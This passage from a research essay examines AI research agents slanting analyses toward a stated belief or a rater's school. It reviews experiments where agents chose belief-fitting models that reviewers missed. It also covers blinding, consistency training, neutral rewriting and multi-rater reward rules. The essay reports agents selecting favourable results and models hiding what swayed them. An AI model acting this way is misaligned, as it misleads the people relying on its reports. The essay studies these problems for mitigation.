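On immigration, the two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, meaning that for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population, the pro-immigration agents' estimate of the change in welfare support was two percentage points higher. Among 42 human teams with known views who had analysed the same survey, the difference was 0.028, so the agents' difference was 72% as large. The agents' results also looked far more certain, with a gap in Z-statistics (an estimate divided by its standard error) of 5.7, compared with 0.6 among the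 human teams. Opposing beliefs also led to different results on the other three questions.

To check whether the gap came from the data, the researchers shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which broke any real link with attitudes to welfare. The agents still differed by 0.008 in the directions expected from their beliefs. A gap also remained when the researchers fixed in advance which quantity every agent had to estimate, and when they switched to OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4.

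The researchers logged every model the agents fitted, so they could separate the effects of exploration and selection. Both contributed substantially to the gap between agents with opposing beliefs. In the first round, these agents got nearly identical results on all four questions. The averages then moved apart as the agents saw their results and decided what to try next. Selection widened the gap further, because on every question the agents' final choices fitted their beliefs better than their average tenth-round results did.

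The way agents measured immigration made a particularly large difference to their results. Analyses that used the existing share of foreign-born residents usually gave negative results, while those that used recent migration flows tended to give positive ones. The odds of using flows were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration ones. The agents also interpreted similar results differently. When simple regressions gave small negative estimates, one anti-immigration agent recorded them as consistent evidence that immigration reduces support. A pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted its estimates and planned to adjust for them.

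That suspicion was reasonable, because the adjustment did tend to make results more negative across all the agents' analyses. The agent's bias therefore came from treating an unwelcome result as a reason to keep looking, not simply from picking a shortcut to the answer it favoured. Mahoney's referees also seem to have checked unwelcome results more closely.

These biases were hard to see in the finished work. GPT-5.4, as a reviewer, passed 137 of the 160 reported analyses (86%), and the pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing beliefs. People with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields reviewed 40 of them, three to each, and at least two of the three passed 31 (78%). The comparisons above include only the analyses that passed the AI review.

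Before the review, another AI agent had checked each analysis and repaired its statistical inference where necessary, so 86% is not the pass rate for the agents' original work. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the other 99, and they were told not to fail an analysis for an unusual but defensible choice. The human reviewers also agreed only weakly about which analyses were flawed. Still, a rater who reads only the finished report would, like these reviewers, have trouble seeing what the agent left out. Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value" to measure how extreme a reported result is among the defensible analyses of the same data.

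### A belief that changed almost nothing

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* used the same survey programme and much the same immigration question, but found almost no effect of belief. It ran each of its two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times under each of three prompts. The default prompt stated no belief. The second began by telling the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. The third, confirmatory prompt told the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

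Under all three prompts, the agent had to write a plan before running any analysis, then carry out the plan and choose a verdict. The task description also included an earlier study's finding of no general effect.

| Runs that reported support for the hypothesis | Default prompt | Stated belief | Confirmatory prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

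The stated belief hardly changed the estimates. For both agents, the average effect of immigration was −0.008 standard deviations under the default prompt and −0.007 with the belief, a tiny shift in the opposite direction to the belief. The small increases in supportive verdicts could easily be due to chance.

The confirmatory prompt raised Claude Code's rate of support from 10% to 90%, but its estimates changed much less. The share that were negative and statistically significant rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could be chance. Codex's verdicts barely changed. Its share of significant positive estimates fell from 15.8% to 5.0%, as the instruction would suggest, but this could also be chance.

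The paper attributes Claude Code's shift mainly to missing decision rules. Under the default prompt, 11 of its 20 plans defined in advance what would count as support, for example negative and significant results for at least four of the six outcomes. Under the confirmatory prompt, only 8 did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without such a rule reported support.

But the paper's counts suggest that missing rules are only part of the explanation. Under the confirmatory prompt, 18 runs reported support, including at least 6 of the 8 that stated a rule. Under the default prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule reported support. The rules were also less demanding under the confirmatory prompt, where only 2 plans required several outcomes to agree, compared with 6 under the default. One run added a rule after finding that 16 of its 18 main effects pointed in the expected direction. Asking an agent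 to write a rule in advance therefore gives little protection unless the rule is strict and somebody checks that the agent followed it.

### Why the results disagree

The two immigration experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Miao and colleagues | *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a check on GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |
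| Comparison | Pro-immigration against anti-immigration | Anti-immigration against no stated belief |
| Mention of the belief | At the start, with a reminder in every round | At the start only |
| Order of work | Ten rounds, each informed by earlier results | A written plan, then the analysis |
| Result compared | One model chosen from 100 | The average of all the estimates, and the verdict |
| Runs | 20 for each belief | 20 for each prompt and agent |

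The number of runs explains little, because each group had 20 runs in both experiments. But 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect on verdicts. If the belief had raised the true rate of support from 10% to 40%, an experiment this size would have detected it only about half the time. A large effect on the estimates is less likely, since the averages were almost identical.

Comparing agents with opposite beliefs makes an effect easier to detect than comparing agents with one belief to neutral agents. If each belief moves the result equally far from neutral, the difference is twice as large and takes about a quarter as many runs to detect. An anti-immigration belief may also have had less room to change the results, because the analyses already leaned that way. Of the acceptable analyses that Miao and colleagues collected from pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral agents,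 71% gave a negative estimate.

Still, opposite beliefs cannot be the whole explanation, because Bertran and colleagues also compared them and found only a modest difference. Their agents estimated a fixed quantity, but Miao and colleagues still saw a gap when they fixed the quantity their own agents estimated.

Having to choose one model from 100 probably matters, because it gives an agent many chances to find a result that fits its belief. Averaging all the estimates would hide that choice. But the choice cannot explain the gap that appeared in the averages of the later rounds, before the agents chose anything.

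This leaves the repeated rounds and the reminders as the most likely causes. The first-round results in the *Garden of Forking Paths* experiment resemble the null result in the other experiment, whose agents planned their work before they saw any estimates. A belief may have little effect on an agent's first plan but a much larger one once the agent can react to unexpected results. The models may also differ in how easily a belief sways them. GPT-5.4 showed a gap in one set-up and GPT-5.5 showed almost none in the other, which suggests that the set-up caused the difference, unless GPT-5.5 is much harder to sway. Neither paper tested its models in the other's set-up, so this explanation remains a guess.

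If this is right, the danger is greatest in ordinary research, where an agent runs an experiment, looks at the result and decides what to do next. The constant reminders are less realistic, but comments from the same rater on every draft could have a similar effect.

### No rater and no reward

All three experiments gave the agent a belief or a goal of its own, but none told it that a person with a certain belief would score the report. An agent told "you are a scientist who believes this" may just act out that role, and might not slant its work for a reader with the same belief. The experiments also did not train any model on ratings. They show that agents can reach opposite conclusions through defensible analyses, but not that a rater's school of thought would lead them to do so.

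Agents changed their conclusions most when they were explicitly told to find support. An agent trained on School A's ratings could learn to seek A-leaning results without being told to, if those results earned higher scores. TIGER showed that training can shift research ideas toward a particular rater's taste, but nobody has shown that it can do the same for the choice between analyses.

The reviews in the *Garden of Forking Paths* experiment also bear on how sure an agent must be of its rater's school before leaning toward it raises the expected score. The earlier threshold, 1/2 + 0.5/g, where g is the gap between the schools' scores, was based on leaning lowering quality by half a point. At the 0.7-point gap from the *PLOS ONE* data, that threshold is above 100%, which rules out leaning. If a well-chosen analysis reduces the loss to 0.1, a confidence of 64% is enough. The reviewers passed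 opposing analyses at similar rates, so the loss may well be small. But they gave only a pass or a fail, and a report that passes can still lose marks on a finer scale.

A rater who sees the whole search could more easily spot and penalise a slanted analysis. Bertran's auditor, which read full transcripts, excluded more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs. Training against such a rater would discourage obvious searches for a favourable result, but it might teach the agent to search in ways the rater does not recognise.

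### Is it reasonable to move toward an expert's view?

One objection is that an agent may move toward an expert's view only because it treats that view as evidence, as a good scientist would.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) offer experimental support for part of this view in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They argue that a model that adopts a user's false claim is giving too much weight to information in the prompt, and that a wish for approval explains less than people usually assume. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions, adding a claim that a wrong answer was correct. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than from the user. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer tended to choose the source's.

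They also found that models that resist users can also resist good evidence. In a test that included questions the models had first got wrong, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Prompts that warned models against deferring to the user also made them less responsive to credible sources. Training a research agent to ignore its raters' opinions could therefore make it ignore valid criticism too.

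In another test, they told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same influence in both cases, so the models did not seem to be agreeing to please the user. This is mildly reassuring, but they also told the models both times that their score depended only on factual correctness. An agent trained on a school's ratings would have learned that agreement raises its score, and the questions it received would often have no answer that a grader could look up.

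The objection also overlooks what an agent learns from the rater's identity. Let H be the claim that the probe holds up on new scenarios, x the data, and v_A and v_B the two schools' views and arguments. Suppose the agent already knows both schools' views, and the developer assigns the rater by a coin toss. The cue c then tells the agent which school will score the report, but nothing about the probe:

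P(H | x, v_A, v_B, c) = P(H | x, v_A, v_B)

The agent's confidence should therefore be the same whoever rates the report. Suppose the data alone give even odds that the probe holds up, School A's arguments double those odds, and School B's arguments divide them by three. Both sets of arguments together give odds of 2 to 3, so the agent should report 40% to both schools. If it counted only its rater's arguments, it would report 67% to School A and 25% to School B. Each of those figures leaves out the other school's arguments, though it might look like sensible respect for an expert.

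The same reasoning limits how far a belief can excuse the results in the *Garden of Forking Paths* experiment. Two scientists with different starting beliefs can reasonably have different degrees of confidence after seeing the same data. They may also prefer different statistical models for reasons they could give in advance. But their beliefs do not justify choosing a model because they like its result. In the experiment, the agents' estimates differed even when the data contained no real link.

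The rater's identity sometimes carries information. A developer might send a probe to School B because somebody has noticed a problem with it, in which case the assignment is weak evidence against the probe. A rater might also offer an argument or a result that the agent did not know, which should change the agent's verdict in reports to both schools.

A harder case is an agent that knows both schools' arguments but recalls School B's objections only when it sees a School B rater's name. Seeing the name improves that rater's report, because the objections are relevant. But the agent should consider them without seeing the name, and the report for a School A rater would be worse without them. A developer can address this by telling the agent to consider both schools' strongest arguments in every run before it settles on an analysis.

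## Hiding the rater's identity from the agent

An agent can write different reports for School A and School B only if it can tell which school will rate its work. Blinding hides the rater's identity and school, so the agent has no basis for treating raters differently. Nobody appears to have tested this on research agents, so the evidence comes from conferences that hide author or reviewer names and from experiments that train models to ignore hints in their prompts.

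### The procedure

A developer can remove the cues described earlier in four steps.

| Step | Cue it removes | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Delete names and stored profiles from everything the agent can open | The named rater and the stored profile | File names, account details and old conversations |
| Have staff who belong to neither school write the tasks | The stated opinion and the school's wording | Phrases that staff copy from a researcher's request |
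| Draw the rater at random after the agent submits its report | The choice of topic | The overall mix of raters |
| Strip identifying marks from feedback before the agent revises | Earlier feedback | The substance of the rater's objections |

Most of the protection comes from drawing the rater at random. If the developer does this only after the agent submits its report, the agent can't use the task to predict the rater's school any better than it could from the mix of schools in the pool. Both schools also rate every topic, so a reward model trained on the ratings can't learn to link School A's favourite topics with School A's preferences.

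The other steps still matter. A model may follow an opinion in its task even if doing so doesn't raise its rating, as Wang and colleagues' models did with users' wrong answers. And a developer can rarely choose raters entirely at random, because raters have to understand the work. If only people from School A can judge a report on probes, the agent can again infer the rater's school from the topic.

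Drawing the rater late also leaves no name for the agent to find while it works. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, hides reviewers' names from authors, but in November 2025 somebody used a bug in the reviewing software to collect the names for more than 10,000 papers, 45% of the conference. *ICLR 2026 Response to Security Incident* reports that there were attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers, and that outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. A later retrospective by ICLR adds that reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. The organisers froze the discussion, restored the original reviews and gave every paper a new area chair (the person who weighs the reviews), so that nobody would know whom to influence.

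The rater's feedback is the hardest cue to remove. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that recent models are surprisingly good at naming who wrote an anonymous peer review. *ECHO* (2026) instead uses the link between an anonymous review and the reviewer's own submission. But style seems to matter a lot. A detector labelled 770 of 1,559 public reviews as AI-written, and models could name the author of only 1–4% of those. Having a language model rewrite a rater's comments might therefore hide the rater fairly well. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) found that guided rewriting made it harder to identify who wrote the news articles it tested, while keeping their meaning.

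Rewriting the rater's comments can't hide what the rater wants, though. A request for more evidence from the model's internals suggests a School A rater, however it is worded. The developer can avoid this problem by drawing a new rater for each draft, so that comments on the first draft give the agent no information about who will score the second.

### What the agent still gains by leaning

When the agent doesn't know who the rater is, it can only raise its average score over the whole pool. The table shows the results for the deception-probe example, again with β = 1 and equal starting probabilities. Each cell gives the expected score, then the share of reports of that kind after training.

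| Raters from School A | A-leaning | Balanced | B-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5, 27% | 6, 45% | 5.5, 27% |
| 60% | 6, 42% | 6, 42% | 5, 16% |
| 80% | 7, 71% | 6, 26% | 4, 4% |
| 100% | 8, 88% | 6, 12% | 3, under 1% |

When the rater pool is evenly split, the balanced report scores best, but the agent writes it just 45% of the time or so. Its half-point lead makes it only e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely as either leaning report. More than half of the reports still lean one way or the other, although the direction no longer depends on the rater.

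When 80% of the raters come from School A, the agent does best by pleasing the majority, so a School B rater usually receives an A-leaning report. Harder training widens the difference between the pools. At β = 2, the balanced share rises to 58% in the even pool, and the A-leaning share rises to 88% in the 80% pool. The difference is smaller when raters are less loyal to their school. With the 2.3-point gap from Mahoney's referees, the A-leaning share in the 80% pool would be about 48% at β = 1.

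If every rater comes from School A, hiding the rater's identity does not remove the agent's slant toward A, because the slant is in the agent's weights and appears whether or not the agent knows who the rater is. A developer who tested for tailoring by changing the rater's name would therefore find none.

The majority gains even more if raters choose between pairs of reports instead of scoring them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) treats the rater's identity as "hidden context", which affects the ratings but isn't an input to the reward model. It proves that ordinary preference learning then combines the raters' preferences by Borda count, which ranks each option by how many others it beats, averaged over the raters.

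Suppose raters always choose the report they would score higher. In an even pool, each of the three reports then wins half of its comparisons, and the balanced report loses its lead. A 51% majority is enough to put the A-leaning report first, whereas with scores it took more than 60%. Choices show that School B raters dislike the A-leaning report, but not that they dislike it by three points. Real choices are noisier, which restores part of the balanced report's lead. Still, a developer who blinds the agent has a reason to collect scores rather than choices. Making the pool even would also help, and panels of several schools do this for every report.

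### How well anonymity holds

The best evidence on whether people can guess a hidden identity comes from peer review, though the identity hidden there is usually the author's. In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017) asked reviewers at three computer science conferences whether they could guess who had written the anonymous papers they were reviewing. Between 74% and 90% of the reviews contained no correct guess. When reviewers did guess, they named at least one author correctly 72% to 85% of the time. Self-described experts on the topic guessed more often but were no more likely to be right.

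The clues reviewers used to guess authorship were much like the cues in a research task. At the conference that asked what had informed the guesses, reviewers most often mentioned the paper's topic (75 responses), followed by references to earlier work, data or code (31). At the other two, citations revealed the authors in 37% and 44% of the reviews with guesses. The guesses were also concentrated in a few papers, with 13% of the papers at one conference receiving 40% of all guesses.

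These figures probably overstate how well blinding would work on an agent. A reviewer who made no guess may not have tried, whereas training rewards an agent for using any clue that raises its score. The agent also only has to guess the rater's school, which is easier than guessing a name. But reviewers had a whole paper to examine, while an agent may have only a short task description written by someone other than the rater. Le Goues and colleagues also acknowledge that supporters of double-blind review ran all three conferences and wrote the article.

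Software can identify authors more accurately than the reviewers did. In *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on manuscripts' text and the author names in their bibliographies. It attributed up to 73% of papers correctly in collections with up to 2,000 different authors.

### Checking for leaks

A developer can use a similar classifier to test the blinding procedure:

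1. Collect everything the agent saw in past tasks, including file names, time stamps and feedback.
2. Label each task with the school of the person who eventually rated it.
3. Train a classifier to predict the school from this material.
4. Test it on tasks that it has not seen, and compare its accuracy with the base rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the more common school.

If 80% of the raters belong to School A, a classifier can be right 80% of the time by always guessing School A. A test set with equal numbers of raters from each school avoids this problem. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of taste in research ideas, asked reviewers to tell real papers from AI-generated proposals and used equal numbers of each, so reviewers could not do well by favouring one label.

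With 400 test tasks and an even pool, a classifier with no information about the rater's school will usually score between 45% and 55%. An average accuracy in that range can still hide a serious leak. Suppose one task in ten fully reveals the rater's school and the rest reveal nothing. The classifier would be right 55% of the time, which looks harmless because leaning raises the agent's expected score only when accuracy is above 60%. But on the revealing tasks, the agent can be certain of the rater's school and gains two points by leaning. The developer should therefore look for individual tasks on which the classifier is confident and right, and rewrite them.

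If a classifier fails to predict the rater's school, the agent might still be able to. The classifier should therefore be at least as capable as the agent and have the same search tools, since an agent could recognise a phrase by looking up who uses it. If the developer really draws raters at random after submission, a classifier can beat the base rate only by luck. A success therefore suggests a fault in the draw, such as a rota that gives School B the tasks submitted on Fridays.

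### Training the agent to ignore the cue

Some cues will get through, and the people who later use the agent will seldom hide who they are. Consistency training deals with this by teaching a model to give the same answer with and without a cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions:

- **Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT)** has the model answer a question without the cue, then fine-tunes it to give that same answer when the cue is present.
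- **Activation consistency training (ACT)** trains the model's internal activations on the prompt with the cue to match those on the prompt without it.

The models answered multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model avoided that answer.

| Model | Before training | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
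| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The open Gemma models improved by 10 to 15 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already the most resistant, gained 3 points from BCT and almost nothing from ACT. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell slightly, from 90.3% to 89.1% with BCT and 87.8% with ACT. The equivalent for a research agent would be to have it write a report without any information about the rater, then train it to produce the same report when the task names an interpretability researcher as the rater.

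Irpan and colleagues point out that this assumes the model already behaves well without the cue. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it doesn't. They first made models sycophantic by training them to confirm users' answers to maths problems. ACT then raised the models' sycophancy by 18.8 points on average. BCT raised it by 10.0 points on average, but the direction varied so much between runs that the increase could be due to chance. An agent trained only on School A's ratings is in a similar position, because its report without a cue already leans toward A and consistency training would preserve that lean.

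The training can also make a model less responsive to useful information. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) compared four methods on two small models and found that correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The effect transferred only weakly to new kinds of hint, and it usually faded when the hint came after the answer options instead of before the question. For hints at the very end of the prompt, ACT and a related method removed less than a tenth of the harmful influence. Training on a rater's name at the top of a task might therefore do little to reduce the influence of comments that arrive after the first draft, and it could teach the agent to ignore valid objections.

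*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) suggests a way to keep the useful hints. It uses reinforcement learning on an equal mix of hints that point to right and wrong answers, so that neither always following hints nor always rejecting them works. A model trained only on misleading hints did worse when the hint was correct, while a model trained on the equal mix stayed accurate whether the hint was right or wrong. But this method requires knowing which answers are right, and nobody has an answer key for a dispute between schools of thought.

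Consistency training may also make tailoring harder to detect. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that after BCT, models mentioned the hint less often even when it still swayed them. This happens because BCT trains the model to copy a whole response written without the hint, and such a response never mentions it.

Their alternative, rate matching, has the model answer many times with and without the hint, and rewards it for showing one chosen behaviour equally often in both cases. This reduced the influence of unfamiliar hints as much as BCT in one model and more in the other, and largely preserved the models' tendency to mention them. For research reports, the behaviour could be a verdict that the probe works. The agent could still define terms differently for each reader, because the reward would cover only the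 verdict. Imran and colleagues also describe, but did not test, a version that pulls the behaviour's rates on several prompts toward their shared average. This version would suit a pair of tasks that name different schools.

Sampling 128 responses to each version of a question, as they did, could be expensive. At the $1.68 per run in Miao and colleagues' experiment, 128 reports for each of two schools would cost about $430 per task.

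A research agent could also become consistent by giving every rater the same vague answer, such as "the results are mixed", which would be of little use. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for an even tone across political prompts pushed it toward hedging, refusals and both-sides framing. Adding a second reward for equally helpful answers prevented this.

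### Neutral wording before rating

Another safeguard is to rewrite every report in neutral language before the rater sees it. The agent's vocabulary then can't affect its score, so training can't reward the agent for using one school's terms. TIGER included this step, though leaving it out made only a small difference that could be due to chance.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) used the same precaution in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, where 79 experts compared research ideas from people and from a language model. A model first converted all the ideas to one style and format. In a small test, expert judges could then tell the AI ideas from the human ones only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Si also checked every human proposal by hand to make sure the rewriting had kept its content.

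Neutral wording may matter more when the rater is a language model. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model write 15 versions of each of 600 research ideas, changing only the style in some and the substance in others. Language-model judges scored the version with better substance higher in only 50.4% of the relevant pairs. Giving the judges a tool that listed stylistic features to discount raised this to 75.9%. But it reduced their sensitivity to style only from 0.566 to 0.501 on the researchers' index, which is a reason to remove the style before judging instead of warning the judge about it.

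The rewriter must keep every claim and its stated confidence, which is difficult. To compare ideas from four sources fairly, *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) put them all in the same format and within the same length limits. It also removed one system's notes about unsettled design choices. The other sources had no such notes, so leaving them in could have penalised that system for disclosing them. But in a safety report, removing such notes would delete the doubts that a reader most needs to see.

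Even a perfect rewriter leaves most tailoring in place, because rewriting doesn't correct an overstated claim, a missing citation or a convenient choice of analysis. The terms chosen as neutral may also favour one side, so it would be sensible to have members of both schools approve them.

### Adapting the report after rating

An agent without access to the rater's identity can't tailor its explanations to what that reader already knows. Some readers need a definition of AUROC or an explanation of why a current model might differ from a stronger one, and others don't. If the agent explains everything, the report becomes long and experts have to skip much of it.

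The developer can restore this help after the rating by giving a separate model the finished report and a description of the reader. This model adds definitions and replaces unfamiliar terms. The developer should never train it on readers' ratings, which would give it the same incentive as the original agent. It might still drift toward the reader's views, as models did in Jain and colleagues' study, so the developer should list the claims in both versions, each with its stated confidence, and reject any adaptation that changes them. Keeping the findings in their original order is also safer.

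*Research Borderlands* (2025) tested language models on a similar task, rewriting the introductions of papers for a different research community. The researchers compared the results with introductions that people in that community had written. That comparison can show whether the text fits the community's habits, but the claims would have to be checked separately.

ITCS 2023, a theoretical computer science conference, used the same order in peer review. Reviewers submitted their first reviews without knowing who the authors were, then learned the names and could revise. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (Shah, 2023) found that reviewers then changed the overall score in 7.1% of reviews, and that these changes had no significant link to the rank of the authors' institutions. Late disclosure therefore seems to have done little harm there, but the reviewers may have been reluctant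 to change a score they had already committed to. A model that adapts a report has no such commitment, so the developer should attach the rated version to the adapted one for readers to compare.

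## Having raters from several schools score each report

An agent that isn't told its rater's school can still gain by pleasing whichever school supplies most of its raters. In cross-school rating, raters from more than one school score every report. If each report goes to one rater from School A and one from School B, a slant that gains points with one rater loses them with the other. This holds even if the agent knows both raters' schools, because raters from the same two schools score every report.

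Nobody appears to have trained research agents this way. The closest evidence comes from language models trained for groups of people with different tastes, and from systems that write for politically divided readers.

### Three ways to combine the scores

The developer has to turn several scores into one reward. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists this among the choices that developers make in strikingly different ways, often without giving full reasons. Three simple rules are to take the mean, to take the lowest score, or to use the score of one rater drawn at random. These are the results for the deception-probe example:

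| Report | Mean, one A and one B rater | Mean, two A raters and one B rater | Lowest score, either panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A-leaning | 5.5 | 6.33 | 3 |
| B-leaning | 5.5 | 4.67 | 3 |

**The mean** is higher for the balanced report when the panel is evenly split. Adding a second A rater puts the A-leaning report ahead again, at 6.33, but this depends on how loyal raters are to their school. If the two schools' scores for a leaning report differ by g points, the A-leaning report averages 5.5 + g/6 on this panel, which exceeds the balanced report's 6 only if g is above 3. With the 2.3-point gap from Mahoney's referees, the balanced report would stay ahead, by 6 to 5.88.

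A developer who knows each rater's school can avoid the problem by averaging within each school first. Community Notes, the system that the social network X uses to add context to misleading posts, does something similar without labels. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give its formula for the rating that user u will give note n:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

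Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is the user's generosity, i_n is the note's helpfulness score, and f_u · f_n is the effect of the match between the user's viewpoint and the note's. If a formula like this placed School A at +1 and School B at −1, it would split the A-leaning report's scores of 8 and 3 into a shared 5.5 and a school effect of 2.5 in either direction. The report would then receive 5.5 no matter how many A raters scored it. Fitting the formula means estimating viewpoints from past disagreements, so it requires raters who have scored many of the same reports.

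**The lowest score** doesn't depend on how many raters each school has. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the agent would write the balanced report 91% of the time after training, compared with 45% under the mean of an even panel. But this rule lets a single rater decide a report's score. If one harsh rater gives every report a 2, all three reports tie and the agent learns nothing from that panel. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, an essay on AI systems that help groups find agreement, also warns that people may overstate their likes and dislikes when a system compares the strength of their preferences. Under the lowest-score rule, one rater who exaggerates a dislike can give a report a low score. The developer can limit a single rater's influence by correcting for each rater's usual harshness and taking the lowest school average instead of the lowest single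 score.

**A random rater** gives the same expected score as the mean over the pool, so in the long run this rule rewards the same reports at a lower cost. But the scores are noisier. In an evenly split pool, the A-leaning report scores either 8 or 3, and its half-point disadvantage reaches twice the standard error only after about 100 ratings. As with blinding, the developer has to draw the rater after the agent submits its report.

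There are also rules between the mean and the lowest score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious reward for cases where the true reward r is uncertain. With β as the strength of training, it is

−(1/β) · log E[exp(−βr)]

This approaches the mean as β falls toward zero and the lowest score as β grows. With one rater from each school, the A-leaning report would score 5.19 at β = 0.1 and 3.69 at β = 1. Hahami and colleagues were addressing a reward model's errors, so using their formula here treats disagreement between schools as uncertainty about a report's quality.

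### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of a lowest-score rule, though it is now two years old and used small models. It begins by showing what goes wrong when two groups share one reward model. GPT-4 played annotators with one of two opposing preferences, and the researchers varied how many belonged to each group. The table shows how often the reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

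| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A majority of two to one was enough to make the model slightly worse than guessing for the minority.

Their alternative first sorts annotators into groups. It assigns each person to whichever of two reward models better predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. After four rounds, everyone was in the right group. The method then trains the policy for whichever group it currently serves worst. Sorting people by their choices matters for alignment research because raters may not fit a label, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that group labels are often missing in practice.

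Chakraborty and colleagues compared the resulting models with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, using GPT-4 as the judge. On three pairs of opposing preferences, the new models won 56% to 60% of comparisons when GPT-4 judged by the minority's preferences. Models trained with a single reward model and a ten-to-one majority won 45% or 46%. The majority's win rates were also slightly higher with the new method.

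*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) later found that the method does poorly when the worst-off group is also a minority. The method learns a separate reward model for each group and so misses what the groups have in common. The paper's version learns the shared traits from all the groups together, and it raised win rates by up to 20%. Schools of alignment research probably share many standards too, such as a dislike of invented data, so a small school's reward model could learn them from every school's ratings.

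There are two reasons not to expect the same success with research reports. First, the groups in these experiments could often both get what they wanted. In one of Chakraborty's tests, the majority liked positive film reviews and the minority liked short ones, and the model learned to write short positive reviews. A research report can't combine the two schools' preferences in this way, because no verdict on the probe fully satisfies both.

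Second, the method raises the lowest group's average over all responses. An agent that wrote half its reports for School A and half for School B would average 5.5 from both. If raters gave balanced reports only 5, the agent would do better by alternating between slants. Using the lowest score within each report removes this advantage, because every slanted report then gets 3, less than the 5 for a balanced one.

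The aim is also different. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) distinguishes between treating conflicting preferences as noisy observations of one truth and treating them as real differences in values. Protecting the worst-off group makes sense when people's values differ. But whether the probe works on new scenarios is a question of fact, so neither school is entitled to a share of favourable verdicts.

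### A report that commits to nothing

Suppose the agent can write a fourth report, which concludes that the probe shows promise in some settings and that the field needs more research. Raters from both schools find nothing to object to and give it 6.5. It scores higher than the balanced report under all three rules. The table shows what the agent would write after training, with β = 1 and equal starting probabilities for the four reports.

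| Raters and rule | A-leaning | Balanced | B-leaning | Non-committal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, known to be from School A | 73% | 10% | under 1% | 16% |
| Mean, one rater from each school | 16% | 26% | 16% | 43% |
| Mean, two A raters and one B rater | 32% | 23% | 6% | 38% |
| Lowest score | 2% | 36% | 2% | 60% |

With a single known rater, a slanted report scores higher than a non-committal one. Cross-school rating removes most of the reward for slanting, but this helps non-committal reports more than balanced ones. The lowest-score rule removes slant most effectively, but it also produces the most vagueness.

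The 6.5 is an assumption. If experts marked empty reports below 6, the balanced report would win under the even panel and the lowest-score rule, so the result depends on whether people reward vagueness.

A result from older models suggests that training can lead a model to do this. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained a model to write summaries consistent with their source. The summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since a summary with few details has few to get wrong. The study didn't involve rival groups, but the agent in the example would be doing much the same thing. Li and colleagues expect a similar outcome if developers train models on Community Notes ratings. They warn that a model rewarded only for approval across viewpoints would quickly find "a safe, bland optimum".

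The Habermas Machine is evidence on the other side. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes this system, built at Google DeepMind and designed to write statements that a divided group could endorse. People in the UK, in groups of about five, each wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafted many group statements, a second predicted how each person would rank them, and a ranked-choice vote over those predictions selected one. People then criticised the selected statement and the system revised it.

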